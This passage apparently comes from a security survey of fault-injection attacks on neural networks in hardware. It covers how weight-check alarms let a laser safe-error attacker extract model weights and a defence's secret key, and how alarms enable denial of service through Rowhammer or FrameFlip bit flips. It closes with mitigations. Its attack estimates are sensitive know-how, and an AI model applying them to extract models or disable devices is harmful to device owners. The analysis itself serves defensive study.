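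This design is harder to apply to arithmetic checks, because their correct result is a difference of zero and some faults also produce zero. For example, Hommes and colleagues found that a pulse during a load instruction set the register to zero.

### What an alarm reveals

An attacker may want to copy a network rather than make it fail. Hommes and colleagues list a laser attack by Hector and colleagues (2023) that extracted a model from a Cortex-M3. It was a safe-error attack, in which the attacker learns a secret bit by seeing whether a fault has any effect.

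The laser in the earlier flash experiments could turn a 0 into a 1 but not the reverse. If the attacker aims it at one bit of a weight and the network's behaviour changes, the bit was 0. If nothing changes, the bit was probably 1. On an unprotected device, inferring a 1 is uncertain because many altered weights do not change the predicted class, so the attacker has to choose inputs for which a small change in a weight is likely to show.

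A weight check that detects every single-bit change in the data it reads removes this uncertainty, because it raises an alarm only if the bit was 0, whatever the input. The ten-class network has about 87,000 weights, so at one attempt per inference and ten inferences a second, an attacker could read all the sign bits in about 2.4 hours and every bit in about 19 hours.

The defence's secrets are at even greater risk. *RADAR*'s key has only 16 bits. If the device read it from flash in the same way, 16 successful laser shots could reveal it, because a wrong key bit would almost certainly make some group's signature fail. The attacker could also learn the secret multipliers of an arithmetic check and then choose errors that cancel, so an alarm in one layer can help an attacker defeat the other.

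Several measures would limit the leak. If the device shuts down after ten alarms, and about half of the bits are 0, the attacker learns only about 20 bits. If an error-correcting code silently repairs the weight, the output is the same whether the bit was 0 or 1, although the repair time may still reveal the bit. If the weights are encrypted in memory, a fault in the stored data reveals only a bit of the ciphertext, which is of little use without the key. A fault after decryption would still reveal the real bit.

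### Alarms as denial of service

Shutting down after a few alarms limits repeated attempts and leaks, but it also gives the attacker an easy way to disable the device. Some defences increase the number of faults that can stop it. In the compiled programs that Chen and colleagues scanned, only 2.9 per cent of the code bits reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing when flipped. With BitShield, a flip in almost any code bit changes the checksum and can crash the program. When they discuss denial of service, Chen and colleagues consider only malicious inputs, which cannot change the code. They do not consider an attacker who flips bits to cause the crash.

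A check on all the weights has a similar effect. One random flip in an 8-bit weight usually does no harm, but an exact check reports it anyway. The device must then either reload the weights, which takes time, or stop working.

Restarting the program may not be enough to recover. Li and colleagues note that FrameFlip's damage lasts until the whole system reboots, because the operating system keeps the altered library in memory and shares that copy with every program that uses it. A restarted program would therefore load the altered library again. To recover, the system has to discard that copy and read a clean one from storage.

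How much this matters depends on what else the attacker can do. Experiments on the Neural Compute Stick 2 showed that someone who can hold a coil over a chip can often stop it without needing to trigger an alarm, and cutting the power is even easier. A Rowhammer attacker, who may have only an ordinary account on a shared machine, gains more from a defence that turns one flipped bit into a crash.

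Increasing delays are often better than a permanent shutdown. If a device waits one second after the first alarm and doubles the wait each time, ten alarms delay an attacker by about 17 minutes and twenty by about 12 days. The device can return to normal after a period without alarms. But the owner has to wait too, so the method suits a lock with a spare key better than a vehicle's camera. A device that must keep working needs either a way to repair the fault, such as a clean copy of the weights and program, or a simpler backup that does not depend on the network.
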